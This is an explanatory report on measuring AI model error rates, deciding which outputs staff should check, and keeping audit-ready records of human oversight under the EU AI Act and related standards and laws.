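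In the first phase, each person watched ten attempts. The diagrams had three to seven boxes, some in a straight line and others with a complication such as a fork. For each attempt, people saw the request and a sketch of the intended diagram, guessed whether the tool would succeed, and then saw the result. Each correct guess earned $0.10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see one, three or five errors (10%, 30% or 50%), which fell on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Everyone then saw a summary of the tool's results.

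In the second phase, people bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a $0.50 reward for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and wrote a request. Because the bid affected only whether people bought the chance, not what they paid, they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought it was worth. The bids therefore measure reliance better than a question about trust would.

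| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Average value of a chance if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by a statistically significant amount with each of the two increases in the number of errors. The difficulty of the failed tasks made no significant difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to lower bids more. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for errors on hard ones, and seeing several errors did not widen the gap.

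Other comparisons partly supported that expectation. Three errors on easy diagrams reduced bids at least as much as five on hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents, but a similar comparison of one easy error with three hard ones fell just short of statistical significance. In a survey, people's expectations of AI also fell more after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched material about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

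The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, suggests that people reacted weakly to the error rate. Bids fell by 6 cents where the tool's apparent value fell by 20, and people who had seen only one error bid far below the tool's apparent value. The comparison is rough because people had to write their own requests and may have doubted that they could, and because cautious people bid less than the average payoff. But the pattern looks more like too little reliance on a good tool than too much trust in a bad one.

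The result on difficulty does not show that people ignored which diagrams the tool got wrong. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on complex diagrams should bid less for those and more for simple ones, which could leave the average bid unchanged. The experiment also made every error obvious, so it cannot show how people react to a tool whose errors they often miss.

### Whether error information improves decisions

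Showing people error figures could correct these misjudgements, but the evidence that it improves decisions is mixed. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year from facts such as their education and working hours. An AI was right on 80% of the 40 scored cases.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
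| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The overall figure barely helped, since anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 80%. It is uncertain whether similar-case figures helped more than the overall figure, because chance could explain a 1.9-point gap in groups of this size.

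Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that the wording of a warning may matter. They had 175 students classify 60 fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that was wrong on ten, all of the same kind. They told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the error rate was 13% in the "20% wrong" group, 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the group with no figure. The only significant difference was between the first and third groups, and only in the second half of those ten samples. The warning did not noticeably harm decisions where the AI was right.

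The group given no figure later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, but the group still followed wrong recommendations most often. These students had a fair idea of how often the AI failed but did not apply it to the sample in front of them. The warning may have helped by making people look harder, since it did not improve their estimates.

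*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, although few studies had tested them. In one of those studies, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), such descriptions led to more accurate decisions in two of three tasks.

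Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught 20 people to recognize the kinds of exam question on which an older model, GPT-3.5, tended to fail. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting its failures. Their success rate rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied some of the descriptions they had been taught to questions that did not fit. The study was small, had no untaught comparison group, and used the same questions before and after the lesson.

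An earlier study with the same descriptions found no improvement in people's final answers. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the AI will probably fail and still be unable to answer the question. A warning in an office should therefore name an alternative, such as the original document or a colleague who knows the subject.

Stringham and colleagues used two tests to choose which failure patterns to teach, and both would also work for an error log. Coverage is the share of all errors that fit the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong outputs that fit it divided by the number of right ones. Suppose 20 of the team's searches asked for studies published in the past year, and 12 of those were faulty, out of 18 faulty searches overall. The pattern's coverage is 12/18, or 67%, and its error ratio is 12/8, or 1.5. The paper's minimum ratio was 0.5, so this pattern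 would be well worth telling users about.

Better information about an AI does not necessarily stop people from relying on it too little. In *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues let people make each decision themselves or delegate it to an AI system they chose from a pool of good and bad ones. Accuracy figures helped people avoid the bad systems but did not change how often they delegated. Even people with full information delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% of what they could have gained.

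The hypothetical team gives users a short notice for each type of task instead of one overall figure for the assistant. The notice for source searches reads: "About one in five has an error, usually an article that does not exist. Open every link."

### A rule for what to check

That notice includes an instruction because people may not act on a percentage. To choose the instruction, the team compares the loss that a check would prevent with what the check costs. It checks an output when:

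error rate × loss × chance that the check catches the error > cost of the check

The loss is the average cost of an error if nobody makes this check, minus the cost of correcting the error. It already accounts for errors that users would notice without the check. The team assumes that a check takes six minutes of a colleague's time, worth £5, and catches 80% of errors.

| Task type | Error rate | Loss per error | Expected saving from a check | Decision |
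|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source searches | 18% | £200 | 0.18 × £200 × 0.8 = £28.80 | Check |
| Data extractions | 3% | £1,000 | 0.03 × £1,000 × 0.8 = £24.00 | Check |
| Draft replies | At most 3% | £20 | At most 0.03 × £20 × 0.8 = £0.48 | Do not check |

Checking an extraction is worth nearly as much as checking a search, because each extraction error causes five times the loss. The formula also gives a break-even error rate, which is the cost of the check divided by the product of the loss and the catch rate. This rate is 5 / (200 × 0.8), or 3.1%, for searches, 0.6% for extractions, and 31% for draft replies.

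The team can use the same calculation to choose how thorough a check should be. Suppose a colleague compares only the invoice total, which costs £1 and catches 60% of extraction errors. That saves £18, for a net gain of £17. The full check has a net gain of £19, so it is still the better choice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) points out that early checks find the obvious errors and deeper ones cost progressively more.

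*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that the time needed for checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of errors does. Checking an extracted value takes much less time than producing it, but checking a judgement can take almost as long as making one. A team can reduce checking time by having the assistant give a page number for each statement. Blanchard and colleagues report that source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

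Even with the best check, a task may not be worth giving to the assistant. A checked extraction costs £5 for the check plus 0.03 × 0.2 × £1,000 = £6 for the errors that get through, or £11 before repairs. If a person takes ten minutes to copy the values by hand, their time costs about £8, which is less than the assistant but leaves out human errors. If people make a £1,000 mistake in 1% of rows, manual copying costs about £18.

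Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this kind of rule to how long a check should last. The model assumes that if an error is present, a checker has the same chance of finding it in each minute, and takes κ minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above:

threshold = κ / (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error loses 600 minutes, so the threshold is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. For error rates above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(error rate / threshold), which is about 6 minutes at an error rate of 3% and 15 minutes at 18%.

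A better assistant may therefore save time without reducing the errors that reach customers. In the model, people who check for the best length of time check less as the assistant improves, so they always let through errors at the threshold rate. Real checkers may not behave this way, but they might, which is another reason to sample outputs before anyone corrects them.

### When the error rate is uncertain

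The error rates come from samples of 100, so the team repeats the calculation at both ends of each 95% interval. The team also includes summaries in the calculation, with a loss of £100 per error.

| Task type | Interval for the error rate | Expected saving from a £5 check | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source searches | 11.7–26.7% | £19–£43 | No |
| Data extractions | 1.0–8.5% | £8–£68 | No |
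| Summaries | 2.8–12.5% | £2.20–£10 | Yes |
| Draft replies | 0–3.7% | £0–£0.60 | No |

The error rate for extraction is very uncertain, but checking saves more than it costs across the whole interval. The decision is closer for summaries. At the observed error rate of 6%, a check saves an average of £4.80 and costs £5, so under the rule the team would narrowly decide against checking. If the team allows for errors that its reviewers missed, the rate rises to 8% and the average saving to £6.40, which is enough to justify the check.

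If the true error rate is 12.5%, leaving all 1,200 summaries unchecked costs the team £6,000 a quarter more than checking them. If it is 2.8%, checking them all wastes about £3,300. Because wrongly skipping the checks would be the more expensive mistake, the team checks summaries for now and uses the results to improve its estimate.

In Lijo's model, too, underestimating the AI's error rate is worse than overestimating it. With the same 5-minute κ, and an error rate high enough that everyone still does some checking, someone who underestimates the rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per task, including losses from missed errors, compared with only 7 minutes for someone who overestimates it tenfold.

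The catch rate is as important as the error rate, because reviewers who approve everything catch no errors. The team should not assume that the catch rate is 80%. When it tested reviewers with planted errors in summaries, they caught 75%, with an interval of 53–89%. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people's ability to recover from AI errors varied with the task and the kind of help they had, so the team needs a separate test for each type of check.

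Draft replies are safe to leave unchecked only if the loss really averages £20. If a reply that leaks bank details would cost £50,000, a £5 check that catches 80% of leaks would be worthwhile even if only one reply in 8,000 contained a leak. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the team would need about 24,000 replies without a leak, which would take nearly seven years at 900 replies a quarter. The team instead uses a program that stops any reply containing an account number until a person has read it.

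A decision not to use the assistant for a task also needs review. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which people use an AI only where they already think it is safe and so never discover that it has improved elsewhere. The team avoids this by giving the assistant a few tasks that people normally do by hand and comparing the results.

### Whether published rates make people complacent

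One objection to publishing error rates is that a low figure gives people a reason to stop paying attention. The experiments show that this can happen when the figure is misleading. Behzad and colleagues deliberately picked half of the AI's wrong answers from cases where its confidence and its record on similar cases looked reassuring. People who saw those figures followed these wrong answers more often than people who saw no figures.

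Lijo tested how a false error rate affected an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a series of business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The test used one AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so the result is more relevant to a team that uses an automated reviewer than to one that relies on people.

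But withholding the rate doesn't keep people alert. The students in Vicente and Matute's study made the most errors when they had no figure, and even the reassuring "80% correct" did not significantly increase their errors. Users without a published rate will still form their own estimate, often from the few errors they noticed.

The team reduces the risk by stating how often the assistant is wrong, printing the system version and date beside the rate, and withdrawing the notice after an update until the team has new results. It also keeps sampling the outputs it has told people not to check. If users stop glancing over draft replies because they have read in the notice that the replies are reliable, more errors will reach customers and the average loss per error will rise above £20, so the team will have to recalculate.

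### Applying an average to a single case

A rule based on average error rates can reduce losses over hundreds of outputs, just as an insurer can set a sensible premium without knowing which house will burn down. But an average cannot show whether a particular output is right. A summary from a task with a 6% error rate may be perfect or may omit the one clause that matters.

The objection is stronger when users can see that a case is unusual. Suppose 25 of the 100 sampled summaries were of contracts, and those 25 contained four of the six errors. The error rate is then 16% for contracts and 2.7% for everything else. At a loss of £100 per error, checking a contract summary saves £12.80 on average, and checking any other summary saves about £2.10. Checking only the contract summaries is therefore better than checking all the summaries or none. Because the sample has so few errors, the team should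 confirm the pattern in the next quarter's sample before it stops checking the others.

Such patterns are so useful that Prunty and colleagues consider a less accurate system with predictable failures easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails without warning.

The loss can also vary between cases. The usual £20 is too low for a reply to a customer threatening to sue for £10,000. Even if only one draft in 100 contained an error that would lose the case, a check would save 0.01 × £10,000 × 0.8, or £80, on average. In its notice for draft replies, the team therefore tells users to have a colleague check any reply about a legal claim, however reliable the assistant has been.

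## What laws and standards require of the records

An organisation that leaves some AI outputs unchecked may have to justify that choice to a regulator, an auditor or a court. The records it must keep depend on where it operates and what it uses AI for. The EU's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules, and they apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

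The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. One covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants and assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The other covers AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, where a failure could endanger people.

Most of the rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. Its main stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

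| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

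The new dates apply to the articles on event logs, human oversight and deployers' duties, whose wording did not change. The regulation did not postpone the articles on monitoring after sale and on serious incidents, which are in another chapter. But those articles cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so the articles will probably have little effect before December 2027.

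A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. An organisation that relies on this exemption needs a version history to show what changed and when.

Suppose the invented team has an office in Dublin, so the Act covers it. None of its four types of task is on the Annex III list, and the high-risk rules do not apply. The team still has to support its staff's "AI literacy", a duty that also applies to systems that are not high-risk. Under the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, employers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The team's notices about error rates would be reasonable evidence that it has taken some steps to meet this duty.

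The team's legal duties would change if it used its general office assistant to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose, so the team would legally become the system's provider, with the same duties as a company that sells such systems. The original supplier would have to tell the team about known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The team should therefore read the supplier's terms before using the assistant this way.

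### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The Act divides duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it under their own authority.

| Article | Who must act | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
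| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale |
| 73 | Provider, and sometimes deployer | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system in use. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

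For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, suggests that the provider review each of its measures for reducing risk and decide whether it needs a record to show that the measure worked. In one of the guide's examples, a system that assesses employees for promotion, the records include each user's actions, the candidates' scores, the assessors' comments, and the final decision with its justification. Software can record the scores automatically, but a person has to supply the justification.

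The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Error rates by type of task help overseers understand those limitations. *Article 26* adds that the people a deployer assigns to oversight must have the competence, training, authority and support to do the job.

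The six-month minimum is short for measuring reliability. The invented team needed a year of samples to compare its summaries before and after an update, and some errors are found only when a supplier queries a payment months later. The Act requires a longer period where the system's purpose calls for one. The duty covers only logs that the deployer controls, and a vendor that runs the assistant on its own computers may hold most of the logs. A deployer should find out before it signs a contract whether it can export the logs and when the vendor deletes them.

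The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to gather performance data "actively and systematically". Some of that data may come from deployers. A provider that only waited for complaints would struggle to meet that standard. A deployer can help most by sending the provider its list of complaints along with error rates from random samples and the number of outputs checked.

### Reporting a serious incident

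A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There is also a final deadline, which runs from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer became aware of the incident:

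- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The first report may be incomplete. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer instead.

An error log for a high-risk system needs to record when the system made each error and when someone first knew of it. It also needs a separate field for whether the error might be a serious incident, because an office's own severity scale will not match the legal definition. If a recruitment system ranks one woman slightly too low, the error may look like level 2 on that scale. If the log shows that the system does this to women repeatedly, it may be unlawful discrimination.

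After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. A deployer that changes its own instructions to the system should save the old ones so that investigators can examine them.

The European Commission's guidance on these reports was due by August 2025. The Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), presented a draft and a reporting template that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that includes the new dates.

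### What event logs and error logs prove

The law requires an event log, but none of these articles requires an error log by name. An error log is an additional record that helps a deployer show that it monitored the system and that people exercised oversight.

| Question | Event log alone | Error log alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system produce, and when? | Yes | Only for outputs that someone logged | Yes |
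| Was the output wrong? | Only if software can detect the fault | Yes, if the entry cites evidence | Yes, and another person can check the judgement |
| How often does the system fail? | No | No | Yes, if reviewers also checked a random sample |
| Did people oversee it? | It may show that someone opened or approved an output | It shows that someone caught certain errors | It can show who checked what and what they did next, if the team also records checks that found nothing |

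The invented article from May shows how the two logs differ. The event log shows that the assistant returned three references on 14 May. Nothing in it suggests that the third was false, since the search ran normally and the link had the right format. The error log shows that a colleague searched the journal's index and did not find the article. Without the event log, an auditor would have to rely on the team's account of what the assistant wrote.

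*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that ordinary event logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from oversight that nobody exercised. It proposes also recording when authority passes between a person and the system, what happens at each oversight checkpoint, how people repair mistakes, and who owns the final decision.

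Article 12 gives this reading some support, because the logs must help deployers monitor the system in use. But the Act explicitly requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A provider could reasonably argue that lawmakers would have extended this requirement to other systems if they had wanted to. The paper's fields are good practice for a deployer that expects to defend its decisions, but whether the Act requires them is not settled.

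One of the paper's two examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after he travelled. A tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said. An event log would have preserved the chatbot's answer, but only a check against the airline's policy could have shown that it was wrong. The invented team's automatic replies to customers would carry the same risk.

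### Two logging standards still in draft

Companies that build high-risk systems will probably look to two technical standards for the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging by AI systems. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the events that should trigger a log entry into three categories:

- events in operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes
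- findings from automatic monitoring, such as signs of an attack, unwanted bias or a change in the model's behaviour
- human oversight, such as a person stepping in

Other parts of the draft cover required and recommended information, storage, and access by users, providers and third parties. According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and logging has costs and can slow the system down.

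One technical standard defines an error as a discrepancy between a value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" value. A logging program can apply that definition only if it has the correct value to compare with, so it can record a failed database call but will usually miss an omission from a contract summary.

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging for the AI Act. It is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The invented team would use it chiefly to decide what to ask a supplier. In December 2025 AESIA still listed the draft as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but the May version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3,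 which was open for comment until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international logging standard supplies the technical content and the European one links that content to the Act's requirements. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

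Neither standard offers that protection yet. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for national comments, which closed on 27 July. The catalogue entry for the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 gives June 2027 as the publication date of its European version. A supplier that now advertises "compliance" with either standard is therefore probably referring to a draft.

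### Financial controls and a US rule on electronic records

An organisation may need good records even when the AI Act does not apply. COSO, a group of five American accounting and auditing bodies, publishes an internal control framework that many companies use for financial reporting. Under this framework, last revised in 2013, organisations should evaluate whether their controls work and promptly report weaknesses to people who can correct them. In 2026 COSO issued guidance on generative AI based on the framework.

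Such controls cover the invented team's data extractions because the extractions lead to payments. Comparing each total with the invoice is a control, and the quarterly random sample tests whether that control works. If the sample contains a wrong total that a colleague had approved, both the assistant and the check failed. An error log that recorded only the assistant's mistake would omit the failed check, which matters more to a financial auditor.

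The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and applies to electronic records that the agency's other rules require, such as those on how a company made a batch of medicine. Companies must keep secure, computer-generated audit trails that show when anyone created, changed or deleted a record. A change must not hide the earlier content, and companies must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

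The rule does not mention AI and applies to few offices. But it deals with how an outsider can tell that nobody rewrote the log, which Article 12 does not address directly.

### What an entry needs to serve as evidence

The ISO/IEC draft defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence and judging it objectively. Someone who was not there must be able to reconstruct what happened. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a doctor who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove that the doctor clicked a button, but not what was on the screen or which version of the model was running.

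| Element | What to record | What it lets an auditor judge |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | The output as displayed, the documents available, and any warning or confidence score | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |
| System version | The model, settings and standing instructions at that moment | Whether the entry is about the system in dispute |
| Decision | Accepted, changed, rejected or passed to someone else, with the final text | What effect the review had |
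| Reason | The fact or rule that decided the matter | Whether the reviewer exercised judgement |
| Time | When the reviewer opened the output, when they decided, and when the output took effect | Whether the review came first |
| Protection | A means of detecting later changes | Whether the entry is the original |

An entry of just "Checked, fine" would meet almost none of these requirements. A useful entry from the invented team reads: "Draft reply 2318, October release. Opened 10:42 with the customer's email and version 7 of the refund policy. Rejected because the draft promised a refund. The limit is 30 days, and the customer bought the item 41 days ago. Corrected reply sent 10:51." This takes about a minute to write, and the software can fill in the version and times. The team would not have time to do this for all 3,000 outputs in a quarter, so it writes out reasons only for rejections,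 serious errors and reviews of legal or financial replies.

Good entries make it possible to test whether reviewers had a real influence on decisions, which regulators increasingly ask about.

To protect the log, the team first gives staff permission to add entries but not to edit or delete them. If a reviewer made a mistake, they add a correction that refers to the original entry. An administrator may still be able to change the file, so the team also uses a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change in the text produces a completely different code. The code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

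code for entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + code for entry *n* − 1)

If someone alters entry 12, its code and every code after it no longer match. An administrator could recalculate them all, so the team emails the latest code to its outside accountant every Friday. Anyone who later changes an earlier week's entries will create a mismatch with the accountant's copy.

This method proves only that an entry has not changed since the team recorded it. It cannot show whether the entry was true when written, or whether a reviewer left an error out of the log. Comparing the entries with the event log can expose some of these problems, for example when the recorded time of a reviewer's check is earlier than the time the assistant produced the document.

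### Personal data and the monitoring of staff

EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, even in records kept as evidence, and to keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act does not override this, and its six-month minimum for keeping event logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise.

The hypothetical team deals with this by setting different periods for different records:

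| Record | Contents | How long the team keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Full requests and outputs | Emails, invoices and contracts, with names | Six months |
| Error and review entries | The disputed passage, with codes in place of customers' names | Two years |
| Monthly counts | Outputs, checks and errors by task type and version | Indefinitely |

The team chose these periods itself, and another organisation might need different ones. Keeping the counts lets the team compare error rates over several years without storing old emails. The coded entries are usually still personal data, because the team can identify the customers.

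A team can keep a log that nobody can change and still delete sensitive text if it stores the text in a separate file and puts only a hash of it in the log. Deleting the text then doesn't break the chain. The hash should be computed from the text and a long random number, and the team should delete both together. Otherwise, someone could hash likely names or account numbers until one matched.

Checking whether errors affect some groups more than others may require data on ethnicity or health, which the law protects more strictly. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union now allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.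 An organisation should therefore not make ethnicity a standard field in its error log.

The log can also show how many outputs each reviewer approved, how quickly, and which errors they missed. AESIA's promotion example identifies users so that an employer can detect discriminatory conduct early. But the same detail could make staff afraid to report errors.

The team had already promised that people could report errors under their role rather than their name. For reviews, it now gives each person a code, and someone outside their line of management keeps the list matching codes to names. An auditor can ask for a name when it matters who made a decision, but managers see only totals. The team also tells staff what the system records and who can read it. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work.

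If the team bought an AI tool to analyse the log and rank its reviewers by speed and missed errors, that tool could itself be a high-risk system, because Annex III includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

### Disclosure in lawsuits

A frank error log can be used against the organisation that wrote it. If a customer sues over a false statement in a report, their lawyer may ask for the log and find that the team knew 18% of its source searches were faulty. Some managers will conclude that it is safer not to measure errors.

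That would not remove the evidence, because the event log would still exist. The customer's expert could check a sample of its outputs and calculate an error rate. The team would then learn its error rate in court, with no record of the steps it took to protect customers. The most damaging log is one that shows a known problem and no response, so the team enters a decision beside every high error rate, even if the decision is to accept the risk. For source searches, the team can show when it told users to open every link.

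The wording of entries also matters. "The summary left out the notice period in clause 9" is a fact that anyone can check, whereas "Careless again" is an opinion about a colleague that would be unpleasant to explain in court. The team does not assume that copying in a lawyer will keep the log confidential, because legal privilege in Britain and the United States does not generally cover routine business records.

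Organisations can normally delete old records under a written schedule, but they may have to stop when they expect a lawsuit. In US federal courts, a party can face sanctions if relevant electronic records are lost and cannot be replaced because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence, the court may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable. The EU's AI Office can also order companies to retain data and documents for the systems it supervises directly, which are mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model.

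The team therefore makes one exception to its deletion schedule. On the day a customer threatens legal action, a named manager suspends deletion of the relevant requests, outputs and reviews, and writes down which records the suspension covers. The team still deletes other customers' emails after six months.

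## Testing from the records whether human oversight was real

The hypothetical team can now show who approved each output and when. An auditor will also want to know whether those reviewers would have stopped a wrong payment or a misleading summary. Financial auditors have long tested whether such checks work, and much of their method applies to AI.

### A control that is described, in place or working

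A control is a step meant to prevent or catch errors, such as a colleague's check of an invoice total. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, people use the word for three things: a statement in a policy, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism operated. For the team's data extractions, an auditor would ask three questions.

| Question | What the answer might be | Where the auditor looks |
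|---|---|---|
| Is the control described? | "A colleague compares every extracted total with the invoice before payment" | The written procedure |
| Is it in place? | The payment software holds each payment until a colleague approves it, on a screen that shows the invoice | Software settings, permissions and workloads |
| Does it work? | Colleagues stop most wrong totals | Their decisions on outputs known to be wrong |

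*Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, separates a control's design from its operation. A well-designed control would catch errors if competent people with enough authority carried it out as prescribed. Testing its operation means checking whether such people did carry it out that way. If the approval screen shows the extracted total but not the invoice, the design is at fault, because even a diligent reviewer will miss a misread digit.

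According to the PCAOB, a signature on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. A name and time beside an approval are equally weak evidence. If an AI assistant gets 940 of 1,000 summaries right, a careful reviewer and one who clicks "approve" without reading will leave identical entries for nearly all of those 940, so their records will differ mainly on the 60 it got wrong.

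The PCAOB also warns auditors not to conclude that a control works just because they found no errors in the accounts. The team might have made no wrong payments in a quarter because the assistant read every invoice correctly.

### What regulators look for

Data protection regulators have begun to ask similar questions about decisions that affect people. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, sets out a test of whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

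The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most believed that their recruitment software only supported decisions, because managers looked at its scores and chose who went forward, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button.

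An average override rate could hide the fact that a manager never overrules one kind of recommendation. Suppose the software marks 200 candidates green, 200 amber and 600 red, and the manager overrules it for 40 green candidates, 20 amber ones and no red ones. The overall override rate is 6%, but the rate for red candidates is zero. An auditor should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of recommendation. The auditor must also identify the right decision to examine. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance, warns that an organisation that gets this wrong can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. For a red candidate, the relevant decision is the rejection at the first stage, however carefully the employer conducts its final interviews.

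In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, issued its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. The checklist suggests measuring the error detection rate and how often people override the system. It also recommends analysing every override, sampling the decision logs (it gives 10% as an example), planting anomalies, and periodically testing whether people can make the decisions without the system's help.

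The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists override rates among the metrics the guidance recommends. The consultation draft from March 2025, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), called a count of rejections a starting point for further investigation. The count can only be a starting point because it depends on how often the AI is wrong and on whether staff feel free to disagree with it.

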